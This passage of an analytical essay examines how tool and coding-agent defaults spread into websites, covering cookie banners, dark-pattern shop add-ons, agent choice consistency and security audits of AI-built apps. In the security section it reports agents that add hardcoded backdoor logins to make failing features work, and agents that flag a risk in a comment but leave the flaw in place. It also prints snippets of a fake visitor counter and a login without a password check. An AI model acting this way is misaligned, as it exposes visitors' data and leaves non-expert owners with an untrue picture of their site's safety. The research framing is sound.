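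Cloud storage produces the same temptation. Datadog suggested in 2022 that teams were writing looser permissions after "one too many 'access denied' errors". Amazon makes this a little harder, since the owner has to remove the block and then separately grant access. Automatic escaping rarely creates the temptation, because an ordinary review looks the same with or without it. A programmer who wants a piece of text to work as part of the page can make an exception for that piece alone. This probably helps explain why escaping lasts better than a block on HTTP, though nobody has compared the two directly.

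Checks at publication could catch some overrides, but they can miss faulty code. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would reject apps with certain kinds of faulty code for verifying a server's identity. When Oltrogge and colleagues submitted test apps with 18 variants of such code, Google Play accepted 16.

An AI agent could make overrides more or less common. Non-expert builders who paste in an error message are unlikely to know whether the agent fixed the connection or removed the protection that was blocking it. How the agent fixes errors may therefore matter as much as the defaults in its first draft. This is an inference from how human developers behave, and the Android studies don't include agents.

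### Old installations keep old settings

AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) of Amazon's 2023 change included the sentence "There is no change for existing buckets." Vendors have a good reason to exempt existing installations, since closing a bucket that a live website depends on would break the website. But the exemption also leaves the oldest and most neglected installations with the settings that prompted the change. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that the spread of public-access blocks was levelling off two years after the change.

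Each server that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out has a metadata service, an internal address where the server's programs can get temporary passwords for other AWS services. An attacker can exploit certain flaws in a web application to make it fetch those passwords. AWS released a safer version of the metadata service in 2019 but still allowed the old version unless customers required the new one. In 2022, 93% of the servers in Datadog's sample didn't require the new version.

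AWS then changed some of the defaults. In late 2022 it introduced a way for a server image (the template from which a new server starts) to require the safer version, and turned this on for its popular Amazon Linux 2023 image. In March 2024 it added a setting that let customers require the safer version for all their future servers in a region. By September 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Some of that gap may reflect greater awareness among people setting up new servers. The overall share rose from 7% to 32%, but that rise doesn't accurately describe either the new servers or the old ones.

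Most of the old servers didn't need the old version. Over two weeks, 70% of all servers had used only the safer one, so their owners could have required it without breaking anything, but fewer than half of them had done so. The rest would have lost no features by requiring it, so probably nobody had looked at the setting since those servers were launched.

A new installation can also bring back an old default. Shodan noticed that MongoDB databases on cloud services tended to be more vulnerable than those in traditional data centres, and guessed that people were starting new servers from outdated images. Similarly, some of the XSS flaws that remain in Google's applications are in older components that Google exempted from the new checks.

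Android's default reached more old software because Google Play required existing apps to adopt the new rules, or explicitly override them, in their next update. Even so, only 42% of the apps that Oltrogge and colleagues had collected by March 2020 were built for Android 9 or later.

App-building services face the same choice when they change their agents' defaults. A new default that leaves newsletter boxes unticked can apply to every page generated afterward, but a studio that published its page a month earlier will keep the ticked box until somebody edits the form. The service could have the agent correct the box the next time the owner requests any change, much as Google Play did with updates, but this wouldn't reach owners who never request one.

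## Did ready-made tools spread manipulative design before coding assistants?

Unlike a database left open to strangers, a manipulative design can benefit a website's owner by bringing in customers or data. Long before coding agents, owners could get such designs ready-made from cookie-banner companies and add-ons for online shops. These tools are the closest precedent for an agent that puts a pre-ticked newsletter box on a yoga studio's website, because in both cases the owner publishes a persuasive design they didn't create.

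### Cookie banners from a supplier

European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before tracking them with cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Many website owners use a consent service, which is another company's code that displays a banner and records the visitor's answer. Owners can usually change the banner's wording, buttons and settings.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues wrote a program that visited the UK's 10,000 most popular websites in September 2019. It looked for consent banners from the five most widely used services that supply them, and could read the banners on 680 sites. The researchers then checked three minimum legal conditions. Visitors had to consent through a clear action such as clicking a button, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and optional boxes had to start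 out unticked. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites met all three conditions, and half had no button for rejecting everything.

| Service | Sites | Treated browsing or closing the banner as consent | Had pre-ticked options | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantcast | 279 | 0% | 32% | 73 sites |
| OneTrust | 165 | 72% | 65% | 3 sites |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 47% | 75% | 2 sites |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 45% | 81% | 0 sites |
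| TrustArc | 68 | 38% | 78% | 2 sites |

Nouwens and colleagues couldn't tell whether the owners had chosen these settings, the services had encouraged them, or the sites were running old versions. But none of the 279 sites using Quantcast treated browsing or something similar as consent, while more than half of the sites using the other four services did. It is unlikely that all 279 Quantcast customers decided against it on their own, so Quantcast presumably didn't offer the option. That would limit what owners could choose, which is stronger than setting a default.

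The researchers also gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that displayed different consent banners during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the banner's first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website owner who earns from targeted adverts therefore has a reason to leave the button out.

For *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) installed ten versions of five companies' consent services on empty websites in 2021 and kept the proposed settings. At least seven of the ten resulting banners favoured acceptance. Six made the "accept" button stand out more than the "reject" button, and one had no "reject" button on its first page. Quantcast's default banner also listed 751 advertising companies as partners, and website owners had to manually remove any they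 didn't want.

Some of the companies sold their banners on this basis. Crownpeak advertised its service as "Made for Marketers", and CookiePro, a OneTrust brand, offered to "maximize opt-in". CookiePro's scanning tool rated one of the empty websites "High Risk" because it had no consent banner, although the site had no cookies.

Toth and colleagues used empty websites to isolate the services' defaults from the owners' choices, but they didn't measure how many real owners keep those defaults. The UK study counted what owners had published, but it had no data on what they started from. The two studies can't be combined to calculate the share of owners who kept the defaults, because they took place about two years apart and the services changed in between.

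### Two services that changed their defaults

Quantcast's consent banner is the clearest example of websites changing because a tool changed. In January 2021 the banner placed a tracking cookie in the browser before the visitor had answered. After Quantcast updated its script on 5 March, the banner placed the cookie only if the visitor consented. Site owners didn't have to do anything, because their sites fetch the script from Quantcast each time somebody opens a page. Toth and colleagues observed the change on their own test site, but it presumably reached nearly every site that used the script, which would make pass-through close to 1. A coding agent usually writes its code directly into the owner's project, so the agent's maker can't correct a published page in this way.

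OneTrust changed a visible part of its banner under legal pressure. In May 2021 noyb, Max Schrems' privacy group, began a wave of complaints about websites that used OneTrust. The service's standard settings then had no "reject" button on the first page, according to noyb's instructions for adding one. OneTrust alerted its customers and changed the standard settings, Silicon Republic reported, but in 2022 it maintained that there was "no problem with the OneTrust solution".

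In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) studied archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. The share of OneTrust banners with a "reject" option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022. They credit the website owners, because noyb had contacted them directly. However, noyb also reported that suppliers had changed their defaults as a precaution, even where nobody had complained. The new default and the legal threats arrived together, so the 14-point rise can't be attributed to either.

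Owners had preferences of their own. noyb filed formal complaints in 422 of its first 516 cases because many companies had fixed only some of the problems. Some added a "reject" button but made it hard to read. Owners most resisted adding an icon for withdrawing consent later, and only 18% did so.

Dimova and colleagues found that, across all services, the share of banners with both "accept" and "reject" options rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024 among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study. They conclude that site owners drove the improvement and that consent services contributed little. Their best evidence is that banners without a consent service improved similarly, which suggests a shared cause such as fines or publicity.

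Dimova and colleagues also argue that if the services had been responsible, "reject" buttons would have spread to about 90% of a service's customers. This test is too strict, because a new default that applied only to new customers, or that half of owners overrode, could have made a large difference without coming near 90%. They acknowledge that a service's default is hard to distinguish from an owner's adjustments.

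Cookie banners can remain manipulative even as more of them include "reject" buttons. *When the Abyss Looks Back*, a 2026 audit, found that manipulative designs had become subtler. It describes fake opt-outs and obstacles to withdrawing consent, and reports that websites often set cookies after visitors had refused them.

### Large differences between services

In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 254,148 websites in 31 countries and found that 15% of banners met a set of minimum conditions. The UK figure was 21%, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2019 figure of 11.8%, because the newer study covered many more services and also checked whether the "reject" button was as prominent as the "accept" button.

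Compliance varied widely by service. The share of banners that met the conditions was 65% for Shopify, 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano. The choice of service accounted for about 18% of the variation in compliance, compared with 0.8% for whether the country's regulator had published guidance and 0.1% for the website's popularity.

This is a correlation, and owners who care about privacy may choose stricter services. Such choices are less likely to explain Shopify's high score. Shopify sells software for running an online shop, and its cookie banner comes built in, so few owners can have picked it for the banner. The score more likely reflects the design Shopify supplied, although its customers may differ from other website owners in other ways.

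Banners made without a service were generally worse, so a tool can spread a bad design to thousands of websites and still improve on what their owners would have made themselves. In the same data, each of the 20 most common services had a higher compliance rate than banners with no identifiable service, after adjusting for guidance, fines and popularity, though Osano's advantage was only about one point. Dimova and colleagues found more mixed results. In 2024, 26.69% of banners without a service had a "reject" option, compared with 55.16% for Cookiebot and 13.39% for Cookies Consent, a free tool.

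### Countdown clocks and invented customers

Online shops could buy persuasive designs as add-ons. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues ran a program on 11,286 popular English-language shops. It opened up to five of each shop's product pages, added the products to the basket and tried to reach the checkout, saving the text it found. Software then grouped similar text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns.

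Researchers found at least one manipulative design on 1,254 online shops, or 11.1% of those they checked. The true share was probably higher, because their method largely missed tricks that depend on colour or layout and didn't cover pages such as the home page.

Most of the designs they found were countdown clocks, low-stock warnings and similar messages, which can be true. To look for false ones, the researchers revisited shops every four hours for five days and inspected the pages' code. Of 393 countdown clocks, 157 either restarted with the same offer or ran out without the offer ending. In total, the researchers could show that 183 shops, or 1.6%, used deceptive designs. This is also a minimum, since they couldn't check activity messages that a shop's own server generated.

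An activity message tells visitors what other customers are supposedly doing, and faking one takes very little code. On the yoga studio's website, it could look like this:

```html
<p id="viewers"></p>
<script>
  const n = 10 + Math.floor(Math.random() * 20);
  document.getElementById("viewers").textContent =
    n + " people are looking at this class";
</script>
```

The line with `Math.random()` picks a whole number between 10 and 29, and the next line puts it into a sentence. Nothing in the code counts visitors. A genuine message would need a server that tracks how many people have the page open, but it would look the same on the screen.

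Mathur and colleagues found 29 deceptive activity messages on 20 shopping sites. Most sites used random numbers or names, and others had fixed messages written into the page. The second-hand clothes shop thredUP combined invented names and places with an unchanging list of products, which it always described as "just sold".

The researchers traced activity messages to 22 outside suppliers, about half of which also offered countdown clocks or low-stock warnings. Code from these suppliers was on 1,066 of the shops (9.4%), including 406 with code from the largest, Beeketing. But activity messages appeared on only 264 shops, so counting installations would greatly overstate how many shops displayed them. Most shops with a supplier's code either used it for something else or didn't show a message when the researchers' program visited.

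Suppliers also weren't responsible for all the deception. Of the seventeen shops that displayed false stock levels, eight got the numbers from ready-made code, including two popular Shopify add-ons, and the other nine used their own code.

Shopify temporarily removed Beeketing's Sales Pop add-on, which had let shop owners enter made-up sales and display them as real. The removal could have helped test whether fake messages disappear along with the tool, but Mathur and colleagues report no count of the messages before and after it.

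### Owners who wanted the effect

These tools are a weaker precedent if owners chose them for their manipulative features, as owners who installed shop add-ons probably did in most cases. A shop can operate without activity messages, so an owner who has them usually looked for an add-on and installed it. With Sales Pop, owners who showed fake messages had also typed in the false sales themselves. Another add-on was openly advertised with the promise that "the plugin will create fake orders of the selected products".

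Dark patterns were also more common on more popular shops, which can presumably afford professional designers. Most of this looks more like builder addition than like beginners keeping a default they hadn't noticed. The tools may still have increased the number of fake messages, because shop owners could buy code they couldn't have written themselves.

Owners' wishes explain less about the design of cookie banners. Many owners added a banner because the law required one, and the banner came already designed. Some probably chose a service because it promised higher consent rates, and *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) argues that many services offer "manipulation-as-a-service". But *How Website Owners Face Privacy Issues* (Stöver, Gerber and colleagues, 2023) cites research that identifies owners' lack of awareness as one cause of badly configured outside services.

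An owner who inspected the banner would also miss some faults. According to studies cited in *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), consent services sometimes record a "yes" before the visitor has answered, or after the visitor has withdrawn consent. An owner who did not know about such a fault could hardly have chosen the service because of it.

A coding agent resembles the Shopify banner when the studio's owner asks only for a sign-up page. The owner chose the agent to build a website, and its handling of the newsletter box comes with that choice. Asking for more sign-ups is closer to shopping for an add-on, except that the owner doesn't have to find or install anything, or decide that a fake countdown clock would be acceptable. If the clock appears on the published page, the owner's wish and the agent's goal-driven default both contributed to it. Separating their effects would require changing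 the agent without changing the owners or their goals, much as Quantcast's update changed its customers' websites without any action from them.

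## How consistent are agents' choices when the user specifies nothing?

An assistant's default can shape many websites only if the agent keeps making the same choice. Replacing an agent that always ticks the newsletter box in its first drafts with one that never does would change every draft, but if the old agent ticked the box only half the time, the replacement would change only half of them. The clearest measurement of how often agents repeat their choices comes from small programming decisions that a website's visitors would never notice.

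### Six decisions with two correct answers

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked coding agents to extend a small app for managing tasks, so that other programs could fetch the details of a single task. Two of the four agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 models. The other two were Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers studied six decisions for which two options work equally well. For example, the app can send a task's ID as a number or as text:

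```python
"id": task.id         # sends 1
"id": str(task.id)    # sends "1"
```

Both versions passed the automated tests. To find the agents' defaults, the researchers removed the app's features for handling tasks and projects, so the agents had no examples to copy. They then ran each agent 15 times on each decision.

| Decision | Default of all four agents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of an ID | Number: `1` | Text: `"1"` |
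| Style of a field's name | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the response | The record by itself | The record inside a `data` wrapper |
| Response to a missing record | Return the error on the spot | Pass the error to a central handler |
| Choice of a priority label | Look it up in a list | Work through a chain of conditions |

For each decision, all four agents had the same default, and they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The exception was one Sonnet 4.6 run on the last decision in the table.

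Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the feature in the app's language and framework, while each alternative adds something the task doesn't call for. If agents also prefer the most direct code for a sign-up form, they will leave the newsletter box unticked, because ticking it takes an extra word:

```html
<input type="checkbox" name="newsletter">
<input type="checkbox" name="newsletter" checked>
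```

But models also learn from existing websites, some of which have the box ticked by default, and the experiment can't show which influence is stronger. It also repeated identical requests for one small app. Studio owners word their requests differently and want different things, so the first drafts they get are probably less uniform.

### Earlier code and written rules

Most of the study's 5,625 trials tested what makes an agent depart from its default. When all six of the app's existing features used the opposite of the default, the agents copied them in 359 of 360 runs (coincidentally the same count as before). They did so partly because the instructions told them to follow the existing code's conventions, though without naming any particular choice.

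The agents mostly copied the code most closely related to the feature they were adding. The app had three files for handling tasks and three for handling projects, and the new feature concerned tasks. When the two groups of files used opposite options, the agents followed the task files in 694 of 720 runs. Which file contained an example also mattered. In one test with GPT-6 Sol, none of the 15 runs copied two examples in their original locations, but all 15 did after the examples were moved to different task files.

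The pattern was similar in four open-source projects. The agents copied the existing way of handling errors in all 945 working results that the researchers could classify, and the existing shape of the response in 355 of 417 (85%).

Written rules overrode existing code more reliably than examples did. For two of the decisions, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol an app whose code all used one option and tried to get them to use the other. Without guidance, the agents never did so in 60 runs. A code example worked in 38 of 60 runs, and a written rule in 59 of 60. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because only the rule came with a statement that it took priority over existing code. GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 30 of its runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only eight of 30.

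The rule worked just as well when it was in an instruction file that the agent reads automatically. In the open-source projects, such a file raised the number of successful runs from none of 120 to 117 of 120.

Zhu and colleagues didn't follow any product from its first version, so this account of a new product is an inference. A new product has no earlier code, so the agent's default decides whatever the owner leaves open. The first version then becomes the earlier code for later requests. If the studio's first sign-up form has a ticked box, an agent that later rewrites the form will probably keep it ticked. This could happen even after the service switches to a model that would have left the box unticked in a new project.

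The agent's choice for a separate workshop form is harder to predict, because the experiment didn't test a new form where the agent could copy only another form's code. A standing rule such as "leave newsletter boxes unticked, even if existing forms tick them" would probably keep the box unticked in both cases. An app-building service could add that rule to every project.

### Which tools agents install

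Agents also choose the libraries and outside services that an app depends on. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code 2,430 open questions, such as "i need a database, what should i use", in four starter projects. Three models answered each prompt three times. In 73% of cases, a model made the same choice all three times. Rewording a question usually didn't change the most common answer.

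Claude Code was very consistent in some categories, choosing Stripe for 91% of payment systems and Vercel to host every JavaScript web app. But 357 responses had no clear pick, and in 136 of those, it asked the user a question.

In mid-2026, the research company Amplifying repeated its questions with newer models for *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The most common pick had changed in six of 19 categories.

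| Choice | Most common pick, early 2026 | Same pick in all three runs | Most common pick, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | 87% | Stripe, 100% |
| Ready-made buttons and forms | shadcn/ui, 90% | 80% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | 80% | Vercel, 50% |
| Styling | Tailwind CSS, 68% | 73% | Tailwind CSS, 63% |
| Temporary storage for speed | Redis, 42% | 47% | Custom code, 57% |
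| Live updates | Custom code, 21% | 40% | Server-sent events, 40% |

A new model can change a default abruptly. In one of the starter projects, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database tool, in 79% of its picks. Opus 4.5 chose it in 40%, and Opus 4.6 never chose it, although each figure is based on at most 15 answers. Newer models also wrote more code themselves, with custom code rising from 11% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 21% with Fable 5.

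These studies have some weaknesses. In the first, Claude Code itself extracted the picks from its answers. Amplifying also sells services to companies that want agents to choose their products, so it benefits if agents' choices seem important. Finally, many non-expert builders never face these choices, because their app-building service may fix the tools in advance as platform defaults.

Agents from different companies agree less about tools than they did about the six programming decisions. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared the two agents in 12 categories, and they shared a top pick in seven. In six of those seven, the shared pick was to write custom code, and the programs each agent wrote may be quite different.

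In some of the disagreements, each agent chose its own company's products more often than the other did. Codex chose Statsig, a testing service that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers about switching features on and off, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of answers about what to run JavaScript with, compared with 13% for Codex. This doesn't show that either company steered its agent, because differences in training data could produce the same pattern. In another of Amplifying's studies, the same questions also led to different picks in English and Chinese.

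*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to established open-source projects. The agents' code used 3,988 different outside libraries, but only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project didn't already have. Most of the variety probably came from the projects, which fits the finding that agents copy existing code. The variety is therefore little evidence against the idea that agents choose from a narrow set of libraries when they build new products.

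Choices could also narrow because models write better code with some libraries than with others. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code that six models wrote with 170 libraries. Quality scores differed by as much as 84% between libraries that do similar jobs. Builders who notice that one library keeps causing errors may switch to another, which would reinforce the agents' usual choices, but the study didn't test whether anyone switched.

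### Do generated websites look alike?

Agents have far more choice in visual design than in the format of an ID, but Shin and colleagues argue in their homogenization analysis that agents' designs vary little. In one example, the models generated a sparse website layout with an explanation that called it a Japanese preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour pages dense with information. The analysis is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how similar generated websites are.

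*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,400 designs by 15 recent models differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). When models from different companies received the same request, their designs scored 0.592 on average. Each model also received pairs of requests with the same goal but different products and content, such as settings pages for two unrelated apps. A model's two designs scored 0.581, while human designers' pairs scored 0.902. Every model could follow the requests, meeting more than 90% of the requirements.

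The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Unlike the models, which received no examples, the human designers adapted examples from public design collections, so two of their pages could differ simply because they started from different ones. Kombai, the company behind the benchmark, also chose the scoring method, though the scores matched human judgements fairly well.

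GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other companies' models, but they also varied least from one product to another. An agent can have an unusual style and still make its users' websites look alike.

The sameness seems to reflect models' defaults more than a limit on what they can do. Anthropic's guide *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) warns that Claude "tends toward generic, conservative designs" without guidance. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that adding varied design attributes to prompts made the pages more diverse for every model tested, so an owner who describes a distinctive look can probably get one.

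Published websites are a better test than first drafts, which owners can change. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built for different real businesses, from taco trucks to IT consultancies. The course strongly recommended Lovable, and the grading rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". The students showed their websites to the business and a potential customer, then revised them.

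Even so, the 73 websites were about as visually varied as 12 completely different designs. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 of them, including those of two IT firms and a barber. The colours amounted to about three distinct palettes, and half of the websites used the same font, Inter.

Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to showing that a default persists in published websites, but it has no comparison group. Small-business websites resemble each other anyway, and the students shared a teacher and examples. Boussioux and colleagues also cite research that found websites grew more alike after 2007, partly because designers used the same libraries and frameworks. They plan to compare the students' work with agency-designed websites from before generative AI and with websites made from templates. Until then, it is unknown how much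 of the similarity comes from Lovable or its model.

### Did one framework turn AI-made websites purple?

A popular story traces AI models' preference for indigo in new websites to Tailwind CSS, a framework that styles pages through short labels, such as `bg-indigo-500` for an indigo background. Its creator, Adam Wathan, apologised online for having used that label on every button in Tailwind UI, a set of ready-made page parts, five years earlier. In his post, quoted in GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend*, he wrote that this led to "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo". According to this story, programmers copied the buttons into tutorials and projects, and models learned from those pages to use indigo by default.

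Blog posts have since repeated this as fact. West writes in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* that "we know exactly why it happens". But Zuo, in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics*, describes Wathan's post as a joke. None of these accounts offers evidence from training data.

Wathan knows which colour he chose, and there is some evidence that AI tools favour purple. SkillsMP's *frontend-aesthetics*, a set of instructions based on Anthropic's advice, lists purple gradients on white backgrounds among the typical signs of AI design. The link between his choice and the tools' use of purple is a guess. Purple might be common in training data for other reasons, including its popularity with technology companies.

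Purple is also less prominent in measurements of recent designs. The students' websites mostly used warm, earthy colours and blue, although students who wanted a good grade may have removed purple because it looked like AI. *Design Theater* (2026) compared interfaces from several AI tools and found that they differed more in colour than in layout or overall appearance. If all the tools had inherited indigo from Tailwind, their colours should have been more alike.

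It is therefore plausible that indigo buttons spread from the framework to training data and then to new websites, but this has not been shown. Showing it would require counting the indigo buttons in the training data, then training otherwise identical models with and without the pages that contain them.

The evidence that agents spread Tailwind itself is better, since Claude Code chose it for about two-thirds of styling requests. In January 2026, Wathan said that Tailwind was growing faster than ever while traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents installing the framework for people who never read about it could explain both trends, but so could programmers who still chose Tailwind themselves and asked a chatbot how to use it.

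## How many insecure agent choices survive into live applications?

Unlike a shared font, a security gap repeated in the login pages of a thousand websites can harm their visitors. Security flaws are also easier to count than manipulative designs because an auditor can often test whether an attack works.

### An audit of 200 live apps

Deng and colleagues audited a random 200 of the 984 live web apps among the 9,041 open-source apps they had collected. AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) in every app, and had written at least 90% of the commits and lines of code. The researchers also checked the commit behind each flaw to make sure AI had introduced it.

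Two coding agents, each working with two sets of auditing instructions, searched every app and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Many described the same flaw in different words, and merging and checking them left 2,125. Another agent then traced each flaw through the code and tried to construct a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined the remaining flaws and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

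The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). Half of those 182 had six or more, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of all the flaws as high or critical severity. The most common kind was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the apps. Injection flaws, in which an app treats a visitor's text as instructions, affected 54%. Two outside experts audited 20 apps without seeing these results and found nothing that the main audit had missed.

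The 91% figure counts every app with at least one flaw, even a minor one, and doesn't apply to every vibe-coded website. The 15 smallest apps averaged about two flaws each and the 24 largest about 12, so a yoga studio's sign-up page would probably be near the low end. All of the apps had their code on GitHub, where many non-expert builders never put theirs, and some may be demonstrations that hold no user data. But the sample left out thinly documented projects, which may have received even less care.

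It is also unclear how much worse these apps are than apps built by people, because Deng and colleagues didn't audit any. They cite OWASP, a web security organisation, which found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, but they warn against comparing this directly with their 64% because the two datasets differ in scope and in how the flaws were found. Apps built by people might also do badly in such an audit, judging by the freelancers who left passwords unprotected unless a client asked for security.

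Older research on AI coding assistants doesn't answer the question either. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot suggested was vulnerable, on tasks chosen to test for known weaknesses. But Copilot's users were programmers, who could correct a bad suggestion before using it. Deng and colleagues call the evidence on assisted programming mixed, and say the outcome depends heavily on the programmer's expertise and review. A studio owner who can't read code gets the agent's suggestions without that expertise or review.

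The audit counted flaws that were still present when the apps were live. It doesn't show what share of the agents' flaws survived, because the researchers didn't count the ones that somebody had removed. If agents had introduced 2,000 flaws in these apps, about 59% would have survived, and if they had introduced 1,200, about 99% would have. The removed flaws could be counted from the apps' public commit histories. People often had little time to remove flaws, since half of the apps in the full collection went from first commit to last in less than nine days.

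### Three ways to get a login page wrong

Deng and colleagues used the code, its comments and its history to sort the causes of the flaws into three classes. All three can lead to flaws in a login page.

What they call memory defects account for 160 flaws (13.5%). The agent postpones a protection and never returns to it, or adds one to new code without extending it to the old. The login code in one live app worked roughly like this simplified version:

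```js
app.post("/login", async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findByEmail(req.body.email);
  // TODO: check the password once we store passwords
  req.login(user);
});
```

The code looks up the account by email address and logs the visitor in. It never checks the password, so anybody who knows the studio owner's email can log in as the owner. The comment marks the password check as still to be added, but nobody added it before the app went live. An owner who tests the page with the right email and password will get in and see nothing wrong.

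Objective defects, where the agent puts a working feature ahead of a secure one, account for 274 flaws (23.1%). When the login page of another app produced an error, the agent added a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws, about one in 12 of the total, to fixes of this kind. This is direct evidence that agents weaken security to get a feature working again, much as Android developers did when they allowed unencrypted traffic to get their adverts back.

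Knowledge defects account for the other 752 flaws (63.4%). Of these, 658, more than half of all the flaws, break a security rule that the request didn't mention, such as the rule to store only a salted hash of each password. These 658 are the closest match to assistant defaults, because the user left a choice open and the agent chose an insecure option.

Only nine flaws came from an insecure instruction. In one case, a project's instruction file told the agent to hide a secret key in public code by shifting its letters along the alphabet. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see an instruction only if it was saved with the code. Still, builders presumably seldom add security flaws themselves, since hardly anyone wants strangers to read their customers' data. Some owners do want manipulative designs, so the security findings are a poor guide to how often builders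 add those.

### What a better prompt or model changes

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would reintroduce the same flaws. For each of 70 flaws, they restored the app to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked the new code. The standard setup was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. They changed one part of this setup at a time and ran each version three times per flaw, or 210 runs for each row below.

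| Change from the standard setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Harness with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

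Asking for production-ready code, without mentioning security, cut the rate by more than half. Unlike the explicit security request that helped in the password experiments, this requires no knowledge of security, so any studio owner could do it. An app-building service could also add the same words to every request. Adding security instructions to the harness worked about as well and requires nothing from the owner.

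The detailed prompts made security worse. According to their logs, the agents followed these prompts more literally and made fewer security judgements of their own. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so a security specialist's detailed prompt might work better. But an owner who pastes in technical instructions from a tutorial could end up with a less secure website than one who writes a single sentence.

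The rate fell by 14 percentage points from the weakest model to the middle one, but was about the same for the middle and strongest models. All three are from the same generation of one company's models, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

The 25.7% rate for the standard setup doesn't mean agents have since learned to avoid three-quarters of these flaws. Claude Code or Lovable built the original apps, while the test used an OpenAI model. The researchers checked each run only for the original flaw, so they would not have counted a new one. They also started from flaws that had already occurred, and some of those would not have recurred, by chance, even with the same agent.

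The agents were less consistent here than in the experiment with task IDs, but all three identical runs still had the same result in 78% of cases. That figure would be about 43% if every flaw had been equally likely to come back in every run, so some flaws seem to come back reliably and others hardly ever.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk but still produced insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw. An owner who never opens the code won't see a comment in it, so Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness stop the agent from finishing until it has dealt with the risk.

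### Databases that answer strangers

The best-documented flaw in Lovable's apps concerns Supabase, the database service that many of them use. On a traditional website, the visitor's browser requests information from the website's server, which controls what is fetched. With Supabase, the browser can query the database directly, using a key that anybody can copy from the page's code. The key is public by design, so protecting the data depends on row-level security, a set of rules inside the database about who may read or change which rows of a table.

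For a table of the yoga studio's bookings, the rules could look like this:

```sql
alter table bookings enable row level security;

create policy "own bookings only"
  on bookings for select
  to authenticated
  using (member_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on row-level security. The rest lets logged-in members read the rows that carry their own ID. If the agent leaves out the first line, the database doesn't apply the rule, and anybody with the public key may be able to read every booking. If the agent writes `using (true)` at the end, every member can read every other member's bookings. The owner's booking page looks the same in all three cases.

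In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this problem in March 2025 on a website built with Lovable. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a program that visited 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It changed each request that a home page sent to its database into a request for the whole table. In 170 projects (10.3%), the database returned the table. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

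Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors, but a Palantir engineer independently found and publicised the same flaw in April. The 10.3% is probably too low for websites that have a database, because the program checked only home pages and the 1,645 projects presumably included some that didn't use Supabase.

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry for the flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. That arrangement would be normal if the customers were programmers, but someone who can't program, such as a yoga teacher, has no way to check the rule meant to protect the data.

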